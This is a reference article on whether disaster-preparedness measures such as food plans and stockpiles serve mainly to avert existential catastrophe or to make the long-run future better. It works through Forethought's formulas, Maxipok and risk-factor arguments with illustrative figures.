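# Whether preparedness measures are neutral between averting catastrophe and enabling good outcomes

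## What preparedness measures are, and four meanings of "neutral"

Preparedness measures are general-purpose steps that help a society cope with many possible futures rather than a single forecast danger. Examples include food reserves, seed stores, rationing plans and institutions that keep working under strain. Some philosophers concerned with the very long run hold that the overriding task today is to avert human extinction and similarly irreversible disasters. Others think that making the future good matters as much, or more. Preparedness seems to suit both camps. Whether it is neutral between the two aims, or justified only by averting catastrophe, depends partly on facts about disasters and partly on what "neutral" means.

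One example of a preparedness measure is a plan to feed a country through years of dim sunlight. Soot from a nuclear war, ash from a giant volcanic eruption or dust from an asteroid strike could rise into the upper atmosphere and block some of the sun's light, reducing temperatures, rainfall and harvests. New Zealand exports enough food to cover its own people's energy intake 3.9 times over, but most of that food, by weight, is dairy, which depends on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily milk collection and large factories. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, therefore assumed that all trade had stopped and looked for the mix of frost-resistant crops that would feed everyone in the country from the least land.

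The answer was wheat on about 97 per cent of the area and carrots on the rest. This would take 19 per cent of the country's present cropland with normal yields, and 48 per cent if yields fell by 61 per cent, the worst case they considered. New Zealand therefore has enough land, but it does not grow enough frost-resistant crops. Present production of these crops would fall 26 per cent short of the population's energy needs even if the war brought no nuclear winter, and 71 per cent short in the worst case. Milk and meat from grass-fed animals, and potatoes from greenhouses or the warmer regions, could close much of the gap. Wilson and colleagues also want the government to look into stockpiling enough seed for one growing season, after which farmers could save seed from their own harvest. The percentages are rough because the researchers took yield losses that others had modelled for a few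 major crops and marine fish, applied them to all food production, and counted energy and protein but no other nutrients.

Such a plan might prevent human extinction, or it might leave a better society in place when the sky clears, but its advocates mostly cite neither purpose. Wilson and colleagues start from a government's duty to meet its people's essential needs. *Food Security in Argentina* (2023), a similar proposal from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a network of professionals who work on preventing global catastrophes, puts avoiding famine first and adds that Argentina's surplus could help avert a humanitarian crisis abroad. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, comes closest to the philosophers' question when it calls a resilient food system critical for "the present day and long-term future", a phrase that could cover both purposes.

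A disaster can also be enormous without causing extinction. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales cites an estimate that around 75 per cent of the world's people could starve within two years of a severe nuclear winter. That would be worse than anything in recorded history, but about two billion people would still be alive. A disaster that may kill billions but leaves survivors who can rebuild is called a sub-extinction catastrophe. A food plan for such a disaster could help prevent extinction indirectly, for example if the survivors would otherwise have died out gradually or in a later disaster.

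### Preparedness, resilience and keeping options open

Some preparedness measures are stores of goods. ALLFED recommends larger local food reserves and stockpiles of protective equipment for the workers who keep food and infrastructure running in a pandemic. Other measures are knowledge and plans. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States could feed itself if farming failed entirely, and identifies edible bacteria that grow on natural gas as one of the most scalable foods. Manufacturers already sell this "single-cell protein", mostly as animal feed. The study's options include plans for expanding its production quickly, as well as bigger reserves.

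How general a measure has to be is a matter of degree. DPMC's *Official Information Act request relating to New Zealand's plan* (2026), a reply from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to a request for the country's nuclear winter plan, reports that a search found no documents. The government would rely on crisis arrangements that work on an "all hazards, all threats" basis. The food plan is more specific, though it would work after an eruption as well as after a war, and parts of it would help if trade collapsed but sunlight was normal. Purely general arrangements can fall short, because a coordinating committee can meet in any emergency but can't supply seed that wasn't stored beforehand.

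Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep or recover its main functions. People take preparedness measures to build resilience, but a society may also have a good deal that nobody planned. For example, New Zealand's main pasture grasses happen to resist frost. Trust and sound institutions matter too. *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (Boyd and Wilson, 2026) reports that an official briefing on hazards, which reached New Zealand's parliament in February 2026, highlights both. Technical measures can depend on these social conditions to work. In the nuclear winter model of *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade*, rapidly expanding cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses and industrial foods could feed the entire world population if trade continued, but conflict or economic collapse after the disaster would hinder the effort.

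*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) places resilience last of three defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from reaching everyone. The New Zealand food plan is a resilience measure, since it does nothing to stop the war or put out the fires.

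An option-preserving policy deals with decisions rather than shocks. It delays or avoids irreversible decisions so that later people can still choose. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, suggests clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless states reauthorise them, and an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. It also suggests international agreements to change the timing of artificial general intelligence and give people more time to deliberate. All of these proposals are meant to guard against lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state of values, institutions or power that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

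### The two aims

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Philosophers dispute how much loss counts as "most", and Greaves compares several rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A permanent worldwide tyranny would usually qualify even if nobody died.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a rule of thumb on this concept. The rule, which he called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of impartial concern for the good, not as a guide to everything one owes to family or neighbours. The rule makes most sense if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, because then the only thing worth changing is the chance of getting a very good one. Bostrom wrote that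 existential risk would be a less useful concept if futures varied continuously in how good they were.

MacAskill and Assadi, writing for Forethought, think that futures do vary in this way, and they describe a case in which Maxipok gives bad advice. In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. That government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. A follower of Maxipok has to support it, but on the stipulated numbers that is the worse choice, because a certain loss of 5 per cent outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The case proves little about any actual world government, whose effects nobody could state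 so precisely, but it shows that averting catastrophe can conflict with enabling good outcomes.

The current names for the two aims, "surviving" and "flourishing", come from MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (August 2025). Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value, so permanent disempowerment counts as a failure to survive, as extinction does. Flourishing is the expected value of the future, given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill argues that this share might be very small even in a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things we now want. He doesn't specify what a near-best future would look like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be.

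MacAskill roughly estimates that the chance of survival this century exceeds 80 per cent and that a surviving civilisation should expect less than a tenth of the value it could have had. Using 80 and 10 per cent, he compares completely solving each problem. Removing every risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while perfecting the future that follows survival would gain 72 per cent. Nobody can do either, and he regards the doubtful tractability of work on Flourishing as the strongest argument against his position. He claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority.

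He also expects Flourishing to be the more neglected of the two, at least in some of its aspects, because people already care a great deal about not dying. Food planning doesn't fit that argument well. New Zealand has no nuclear winter plan, and Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) complained in *New government document on hazards* that the draft of the country's hazards briefing left out sun-blocking catastrophes. In her foreword to the proposal from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an Argentine official noted that her country's national disaster plan didn't cover such scenarios. Researchers count both countries among the places best able to keep farming through a nuclear winter. Two governments are thin evidence, but in both countries the wish to survive had not led to a plan for these scenarios.

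*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. It defines the opposite, an existential eucatastrophe, as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. The origin of life is probably one example. (Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.) Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

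Existential hope only loosely matches Flourishing. On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's account, humanity would also achieve a eucatastrophe by getting past a "great filter", a barrier that it had only a small chance of passing, and the gain could consist entirely in better odds of survival. They add that some people avert specific threats and so reduce existential risk, while others steer towards a world "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come" and so increase existential hope. Here preparedness counts as a source of hope, but five years later Cotton-Barratt and two other colleagues listed resilience among the defences against extinction. Both classifications can be right, since readiness may keep people alive and also leave them better placed afterwards. How an author classifies preparedness therefore doesn't settle what it is for.

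### Four senses of "neutral"

Someone who calls preparedness neutral could mean at least four things. The classification below is this reference's own.

A measure is neutral in aim if people can choose it without deciding between the two goals. The food plan is clearly neutral in this sense, since a minister who has never heard of Maxipok can pay for a seed store to feed the population. The temporary ban on space settlement is different, at least as Forethought presents it, because MacAskill and Assadi offer it as a way to steer the long-term trajectory of civilisation. Someone who thought that only existential risk mattered would want another argument for it.

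A measure is neutral in effect if its existential impact and its trajectory impact are both positive, whatever anyone intended. Existential impact is the part of a measure's expected value that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. Trajectory impact is the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe occurs. (Forethought gives a formula for the split.) Requiring the two to be equal would be a much stricter test, which few measures of any sort would pass. The strong world government is not neutral in effect, because its existential impact is positive but its trajectory impact is negative.

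In this sense, it is uncertain whether the food plan is neutral. If two billion people would survive a nuclear winter anyway, feeding New Zealand may barely change the odds of extinction, and most of the plan's long-term value would come from the institutions and knowledge that five million well-fed people could carry through the bad decade. If survivors elsewhere would probably die out later, more of the value would come from averting extinction. Crop modelling can't show which case is right, because it estimates how many people could eat, and the split depends on what they and their descendants would go on to do. So the plan can be clearly neutral in aim while the crop figures leave open whether it is lopsided in effect.

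A measure is neutral in justification if people with either priority have reason to back it. This sense is easy to confuse with neutrality in effect, but a measure can have one without the other. Suppose the food plan changed only the probability of extinction. Someone who cared most about Flourishing would still have a reason to support it, provided they expected the future to be good on balance, since humanity has to survive to flourish. But if the plan only improved futures in which humanity was going to survive anyway, a strict follower of Maxipok would have no reason to support it. The two camps can therefore agree more easily on measures that work through survival, which is one reason people suspect that preparedness rests on the aim of averting catastrophe.

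Having a reason to back something is also a modest standard, since both camps might approve of the seed store but spend their money elsewhere, one on preventing nuclear war and the other on constitutional design.

Finally, a measure may be neutral toward what it protects, preserving good and bad arrangements alike. This kind of neutrality is closer to a defect, though the other three sound like merits. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years through mass surveillance, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and no humans survive. A good food plan would keep the regime's subjects alive, but still under surveillance. By Bostrom's definition, the existential catastrophe happened when the regime arose, so the plan would save every life on Earth without averting an existential catastrophe. Reauthorisation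 clauses are neutral in a similar way, since they reopen good treaties along with bad ones.

The New Zealand plan is not fully neutral in this sense. Wilson and colleagues warn that an unprepared government might have to ration diesel and fertiliser, ban farmers from feeding edible crops to livestock, and suspend beer brewing. Preparation could spare people some of these controls, but it can also mean writing them down in advance. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales asks Argentina for legal frameworks for food rationing, and whichever government was in office when sunlight was reduced would inherit those laws.

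## How to split a measure's value between the two aims

Nobody has estimated how much New Zealand's food plan would change the probability of an existential catastrophe, or how much better it would make a future without one. With even rough figures for both, we could calculate whether the plan is neutral in effect. MacAskill and Assadi give the formula in their Forethought paper, as part of their case against Maxipok.

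The formula compares a measure, x, with a baseline action, b, which MacAskill and Assadi describe as wasting the time or money under one's control. P stands for the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K for the expected value of the future if none does. So Px is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if people take the measure, and Pb is the probability if they waste the money instead. The measure is worth more than the baseline by:

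(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term, existential impact, is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value a catastrophe-free future would have without the measure. The second, trajectory impact, is the improvement in the value of such a future multiplied by the probability of reaching one with the measure in place. Their sum is PxKx − PbKb, the expected value of the future with the measure minus its expected value without it. This works because catastrophe counts as zero on the value scale.

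### A stockpile in numbers

Suppose a group of countries builds a large stockpile of food, seed and medicine. The stockpile raises the probability of survival, P, from 0.80 to 0.81. It also raises the value of the future if we survive, K, from 0.10 to 0.102, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. These figures are illustrative. The stockpile's existential impact is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.002 = 0.00162. Trajectory impact therefore makes up 62 per cent of the total, even though P rose five times as much as K.

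Quality contributes so much here because it started so low. P rose by 1.25 per cent of its starting value and K by 2 per cent, and for small changes the larger proportional rise contributes more. If K had started at 0.50 and risen to 0.502, trajectory impact would still be 0.00162, but existential impact would be 0.005, about three quarters of the total. Two people can therefore agree on what the stockpile does but disagree about which aim it mainly serves, because they disagree about how good the future would be without it.

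A rise of 2 per cent in K is a lot to expect from a stockpile, since K covers the whole future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws that future as a curve of value over time, with the area under the curve as the total. If humanity reaches every later stage somewhat earlier, which he calls an advancement, the benefit is roughly the time saved multiplied by the difference between the value of a year at the end of the future and the value of a year now. The length of the future is not part of the calculation. This result assumes that something outside human control, such as an asteroid, determines when humanity ends.

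Suppose the stockpile's only lasting effect is to let civilisation recover from a disaster ten years sooner, and that humanity lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. The gain is at most ten years at the final level of value. If that level is close to the average, K rises from 0.10 to about 0.100001. But if humanity's own technology causes its end, and the end therefore also comes ten years sooner, the faster recovery brings no long-run gain in Ord's simplest model.

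Unlike a faster recovery, a permanent rise in the level of value is worth more the longer the future lasts. To bring K to 0.102, the stockpile would have to change the kind of society humanity ends up with, for example by preserving democracy through a famine that would otherwise have ended it for good. Ord designed his model for small shifts, and the collapse of a civilisation isn't small, so the calculation gives only an order of magnitude. But the gap between 0.100001 and 0.102 is wide enough to show that faster recovery alone can't have much trajectory impact.

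When a measure raises both P and K, part of the benefit comes only from the combination, since more futures survive and each of them is better. MacAskill and Assadi's formula counts this part as trajectory impact. It is negligible in the stockpile example, at 0.00002, but it matters when the changes are large. On MacAskill's figures, making survival certain would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and making what follows survival as good as possible would gain 72 per cent. Doing both would gain 92 per cent, which is 18 points more than the sum of the separate gains.

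### What a gain in survival can cost

Some measures raise survival (P) but lower quality (K). Such a measure beats the baseline only if PxKx is greater than PbKb, which means K must fall by less than (Px − Pb)/Px of its baseline value.

The strong world government in Forethought's example fails this test. If bioterrorism is the only danger, the government raises P from 0.99 to 1, so the tolerable loss is 1 per cent, but the actual loss is 5 per cent. Its existential impact is 1 per cent of Kb and its trajectory impact is minus 5 per cent of Kb. It would break even only if it removed a risk of 5 per cent.

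The level of K cancels out of this condition, so someone who expects a wonderful future and someone who expects a mediocre one reach the same verdict. The level of P doesn't cancel, and maxipok is a better guide when survival is less likely. If other dangers limit the chance of survival to 80 per cent and the government raises it to 81, the tolerable loss grows slightly, to 1.23 per cent. If the chance of survival were only 10 per cent and the government raised it to 11, the tolerable loss would be about 9 per cent, and forming the government would be the better choice despite the damage.

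The same test applies to preparedness measures that leave lasting powers behind. Suppose an emergency plan raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent, but also adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent regime under which the future would be half as good as otherwise expected. That lowers K by 1.25 per cent, just enough to cancel the benefit. The loss is this large because the regime is permanent. Ten years of rationing under the same regime, followed by a full return to normal, would barely reduce K.

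Some readers think such cases treat Maxipok unfairly. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a short forum version of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, points out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and argues that it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. On that view, a single invented counterexample is only weak evidence against it. The commenter also wants practical guidance for finding better options, not just proof that some exist.

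The objection has force against the world government, but that is an unusual sort of choice. In ordinary preparedness, the rule can rank good measures in the wrong order even without such a conflict. Suppose the money for the stockpile could instead pay for disease surveillance that raised P from 0.80 to 0.815 and left K alone. A follower of Maxipok would choose surveillance over the stockpile, even though surveillance is worth 0.0015 and the stockpile 0.00262. Such errors would disappear if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, but MacAskill and Assadi reject this claim, which they call Dichotomy.

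### A point of survival against a point of flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, addresses how much each aim is worth in general, not how much one measure contributes to each. Its "SF model" takes the expected value of the long-run future to be Surviving multiplied by Flourishing, or S × F. S covers only this century. F is measured against the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

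With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.08. Adding one percentage point to S raises it to 0.081, and adding one point to F raises it to 0.088, so a point of F adds eight times as much as a point of S. In general, the ratio is S divided by F. This is why a fifth of a point in quality outweighed a whole point of survival in the stockpile example. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival this century.

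MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. S falls 20 points short of certainty, so removing 1 per cent of that shortfall adds 0.2 points to S and 0.0002 to the expected value. F falls 90 points short, so removing 1 per cent of that adds 0.9 points to F and 0.0072 to the expected value, 36 times as much. The answer depends heavily on the starting estimates:

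| S | F | Value of one point of F, relative to one point of S | Value of a 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to the same cut for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell estimate a difference in scale of around 100 times. They also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two considerations roughly cancel. None of these ratios shows how much a given measure would change S or F. The stockpile closes 5 per cent of the gap in survival and only about 0.2 per cent of the gap in flourishing, yet most of its value comes from flourishing.

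Preparedness is harder to classify as work on survival or on Flourishing than it appears in the model. Forethought's examples of why work on survival is often easier include bunkers and stockpiles of protective equipment, which a single company, foundation or country can build without persuading anyone else. Work on Flourishing more often requires regulation, sometimes international. But in *Better Futures*, the essay series the paper supplements, MacAskill (2025) lists preventing sub-extinction catastrophes among the ways to steer civilisation's trajectory. A stockpile of protective equipment could serve both aims in the same pandemic.

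The time limit creates another difficulty, because MacAskill and Trammell reach S × F by assuming that present action can't change the chance of surviving the centuries after 2100. That chance is then the same for every option and drops out of the comparison. This assumption fits resilience poorly, since a society that still has good seed banks and practised institutions in 2100 may be safer in 2200 too. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the assumption isn't strictly true, but they think relaxing it would strengthen their case, because work on survival in later centuries would look more like work on Flourishing than like work on survival now. MacAskill and Assadi's P has no end date, however, so in their formula the same lasting safety would count as existential impact.

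The splits also differ in where they draw the line between a catastrophe and a disappointing future. In the SF model, a future counts as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose the stockpile stops a famine from bringing a permanent dictatorship to power. Preventing the dictatorship raises S if it would have been worth 0.05 per cent of the best feasible future, but F if it would have been worth 1 per cent, even though 1 per cent is only a tenth of the value that MacAskill expects from survival. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* would call most harmful forms of lock-in existential catastrophes, suspecting that they would leave civilisation with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had.

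Ord's model suggests another way to split the total, into the average value of the future and its duration. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill discusses that model and calls lengthening the future "ensuring civilisational survival" and raising its average value "effecting a positive trajectory change". Preventing a long-lived tyranny would then be a trajectory change, however terrible the tyranny was. So anyone who claims that preparedness works mainly through survival, or mainly through trajectory, needs to specify which of these definitions they are using.

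Existential impact may also be smaller than the fall in the risk of human extinction. Forethought considers it more likely than not that, if humans alone died out, another species would eventually develop a civilisation. If the chance of this were 60 per cent and the successors' future were as valuable as ours, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would raise S by only 0.4 points, and the stockpile's existential impact would fall from 0.001 to 0.0004. This reasoning suits a pandemic that kills only humans, but it is weaker for a catastrophe that blocks sunlight for years, which might also wipe out many of the species that could succeed us.

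### Which world gets saved

The calculations so far give a rescued future the same value as any other. MacAskill credits Trammell with the objection that rescued futures are likely to be worse than average, since a world that needs rescuing probably has other things wrong with it.

Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19 per cent and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2 per cent. In the badly run state, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. F therefore averages 10 per cent and the risk averages 20 per cent, as before. If people learn that a catastrophe would have happened had they not prevented it, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run state, because that state contributes 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk. The expected value of the future they rescued is 0.95 × 1 per cent plus 0.05 ×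 19 per cent, or 1.9 per cent. A point of survival is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

The discount is slightly larger than that, because F is an average over futures that survive, and well-run worlds survive more often. The starting figure should therefore be about 12 per cent rather than 10.

This correction shows that a negative trajectory impact isn't always a sign of harm. Suppose a measure only cuts the risk in each state by a twentieth, from 2 to 1.9 per cent and from 38 to 36.1 per cent. Survival rises from 80 to 81 per cent, and life gets no worse in either state. But most of the rescued worlds are badly run, so the average value of surviving futures falls from about 12.0 to 11.9 per cent. Similarly, a hospital that begins to save its sickest patients may send people home in worse health on average. MacAskill and Assadi's formula gives the measure an existential impact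 of 0.0012 and a trajectory impact of minus 0.0010. A measure can therefore fail the test of neutrality in effect merely because most of the worlds it rescues are badly run.

Working state by state avoids the problem. Suppose the stockpile cuts both risks by a twentieth and also adds 0.2 points to F in each state. The rescues are worth 0.01 × 1.9 per cent, or 0.00019. The improvements are worth 0.81 × 0.2 per cent, or 0.00162, as before. About nine tenths of the stockpile's value now comes from making futures better, up from 62 per cent. The discount does not reduce the value of the improvements because nearly all of them occur in worlds that would have survived anyway, and well-run worlds make up 61 per cent of those. MacAskill and Trammell likewise see no strong reason to expect unusually low chances of survival in worlds where people manage to raise F.

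That calculation assumes that the stockpile improves every future equally, but most of the food in a real stockpile helps only if a disaster comes. If the disaster is a nuclear war, and badly run worlds are 19 times as likely to have one, then needing the food is as strong a sign of a badly run world as needing a rescue. Survivors should expect a future worth 1.9 per cent. Improving that future by a fiftieth adds 0.038 percentage points, whereas improving an average future by a fiftieth would add 0.2. In this case, the discount reduces trajectory impact by the same proportion as existential impact.

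Unlike a war, an eruption or an asteroid is no more likely to strike a badly run world than a well-run one. Its occurrence is therefore no evidence that a society is badly run, and a society that survives can still expect an average future. A food plan equally likely to be used after an eruption or a war would protect a future worth about 6 per cent on average, so general measures should be discounted less than measures aimed only at war. The discount does not apply to benefits that arrive every year whether or not disaster strikes, such as better-run ministries.

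Other evidence could raise or lower the estimated value of averting a catastrophe. A government that stores seed for a decade when it may no longer be in power is probably better run than most, which makes the future it protects look more promising. But a world that has just escaped one catastrophe probably faces a high risk of another, which lowers the value of any single rescue. This favours measures that keep working afterwards over those that stop one particular threat. Forethought also describes a case where rescued futures could be better than average. If advanced AI needs surprisingly little computing power, the danger of an AI takeover is greater, but so is the value each unit of computing could eventually produce. MacAskill and Trammell think the pessimistic effect is probably stronger, but they call the matter debatable.

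All of this assumes that humanity will probably survive. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the opposite case. The worlds where humanity survives are then unusual, perhaps because terrorist attacks on data centres halted AI development or a collapse destroyed most human knowledge. They are harder to predict, and they differ so much that a reform could help in one and do damage in another. The upheaval that saved them may also have undone earlier policy work.

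These problems affect constitutional design, standing committees and emergency laws more than a seed store. A seed store is useful after many kinds of upheaval, even if nobody predicted the right one. If the chance of survival is as high as MacAskill thinks, most surviving worlds will be fairly ordinary and the worry is minor.

### When many things have to go right

K is a single number, but many things could determine how good the future is. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value might be the product of several largely independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. On this model, one very low factor makes the total low even if the others are high. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. A future full of happy, free and identical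 clones might likewise fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 999 in 1,000 has a value of about 0.48. Very good futures are rare because they need a high score on every factor.

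A measure that improves many factors at once does well on this model. Raising all five by 10 per cent makes the future 1.61 times as valuable (1.1 to the fifth power). If value were the average of the factors, the same improvement would raise it by only 10 per cent. But breadth itself adds less than it might seem from these figures. Raising one factor alone by 50 per cent would multiply the value by 1.5, nearly as much as five gains of 10 per cent. For small changes the difference almost disappears, since five gains of 1 per cent raise the value by 5.1 per cent and a single gain of 5 per cent raises it by 5 per cent. A permanent gain of only 0.4 per cent in each of five factors would match the stockpile's 2 per cent rise in K.

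In the model, improving the weakest factor raises the product much more than improving any other factor by the same amount. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of six, adding 0.01 to every score raises the product by about 41 per cent, and 33 of those percentage points come from raising the lowest score from 0.03 to 0.04. Anyone who knew which factor was weakest would do best to work on it. People who don't know have a reason to prefer general measures, which might happen to improve it.

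Resilience fits this description poorly if "reaching" a factor means improving it. Most of the flaws that Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about are moral mistakes that a rich and peaceful society could make without noticing. It might treat digital minds as property, misjudge how large the population should be, divide up other star systems badly, or ban the most valuable things in life. Food reserves don't affect any of these decisions, though trusted institutions might affect several, because they influence how a society makes decisions. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that nearly everything depends on whether humanity reflects thoroughly before it decides how to use its resources. If that is right, resilience would matter mainly by helping to keep such reflection possible.

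Resilience more plausibly protects many factors from falling together. A catastrophe can damage health, freedom, trust and knowledge at the same time. If it permanently lowered five factors by 10 per cent each, the future would keep only 59 per cent of its value. If such a catastrophe had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a measure that prevented all of that damage would save about 4 per cent of the future's value, twice the rise in K assumed for the stockpile. The result depends on the damage being permanent, as it did for the world government, and on the measure working almost perfectly.

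It also matters whether the factors depend on each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy version treats them as independent, but in Trammell's two states everything tends to go well or badly together. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value of the future would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03. Whatever makes a society well run in general would then be worth more than improving any single factor, and preparedness would be valuable to the extent that it helped make society well run.

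A general measure can also raise some factors at the expense of another. Raising four factors by 10 per cent each multiplies the value of the future by 1.46, but a 32 per cent fall in the fifth cancels that gain. An emergency system that made people healthier, safer, richer and better informed could still leave the future worse if it permanently took away a third of their freedom.

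## Whether indirect reduction of existential risk is justification enough

A follower of Maxipok can defend food reserves without caring how good the surviving future would be. Famines and wars weaken a society's defences against worse dangers, so preparing for them lowers existential risk indirectly, even when the disaster itself would leave billions alive. If preparedness matters in the long run only because of this indirect effect, then reducing existential risk is enough to justify it.

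### Risk factors and layers of defence

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord calls anything that raises total existential risk a risk factor, even if it couldn't destroy humanity's potential by itself, and anything that lowers the total a security factor. War between great powers is a risk factor because it could end the cooperation that countries need to control dangerous technologies. Ord measures a risk factor by how many percentage points lower total risk would be without it, which makes it easy to compare with a specific threat such as an asteroid.

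Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the natural part of that risk at only one in 10,000. A factor that contributed just a 1,600th of the total would therefore matter as much as all asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases combined, and Ord thinks great-power war may well contribute that much. By the same figures, a food plan could do little to reduce existential risk by saving the survivors of an eruption, since even removing all natural risk would lower the total by only 0.01 percentage points. Most of the plan's effect on existential risk would have to come from helping people survive a nuclear war, or from easing tensions in a hungry world where governments might otherwise start one.

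Ord's goal is existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects his passages on the idea, explains that reaching it requires humanity to preserve its potential by escaping immediate dangers and to protect that potential by building lasting safeguards. Ord counts general resilience as protection, along with changes to norms and institutions, and notes that none of this requires people to foresee every future risk.

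Protection matters because even a small risk accumulates over time. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90 per cent, however long the future lasted. Ord thinks constant effort might be enough to produce such a decline, since an institution or a piece of knowledge can keep reducing the risk for many centuries.

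Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability that a given danger leads to extinction by multiplying the probabilities that it causes a catastrophe (c), that the catastrophe becomes global (g) and that the global catastrophe ends in extinction (e). Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. Suppose, for illustration, that c, g and e for nuclear war are 20 per cent, 50 per cent and 1 per cent. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 per cent. A food plan that halved e would halve this probability, and so would a diplomatic breakthrough that halved the chance of war.

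Because the three probabilities are multiplied together, halving any of them has the same effect, so they advise spending on whichever one can be halved most often for the money. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money spent on lowering g would do little. It would be better spent on deflecting the asteroid beforehand and securing food for afterwards. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among them, since the cheap improvements in any single layer run out.

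The three researchers also treat global catastrophes as risk factors, because a catastrophe that doesn't cause extinction may still weaken all three layers of defence against the next one. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. An attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither could alone.

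This is a good reason to expect that preparing for sub-extinction catastrophes has some effect on existential risk, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it is an open question how often a collapsed civilisation would fail to recover. If e were one in 10,000 in the nuclear example instead of one in 100, halving it would remove only a hundredth as much risk. They conclude that if even great destruction barely changes the odds of extinction, people should concentrate on the dangers most likely to get past resilience.

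### Broad and targeted efforts

Bostrom's rule leaves open whether people should reduce existential risk through specific projects or through general improvements. In a 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. He described his thoughts as preliminary.

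He defines broad efforts as those that rely on "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", and targeted efforts as those that aim at more specific effects on the far future. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, which reproduces these definitions, distinguishes two things "broad" can mean, the number of causal steps between an action and its result, and the number of different causal paths. Preparedness measures differ on both. A seed store works in a few steps: people plant the seed, harvest the crop and stay alive. It can help after a war, an eruption or an asteroid strike, but always in the same way. Trust in government works through more steps and many more paths, most of which nobody could list beforehand.

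Our ignorance of how to reduce existential risk is a better reason to favor broad efforts than their historical record is. Supporters often point out that general gains in knowledge, wealth and institutions have a better record than attempts to steer the distant future. But we can learn little from that record about extinction, which hasn't happened and which people have tried to prevent for only a few decades. A reader of *Against Maxipok* complained that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk, since people can't even tell whether slowing AI development or pressing on with it would be safer. Countries can still take broad measures, such as storing seed, without settling that dispute.

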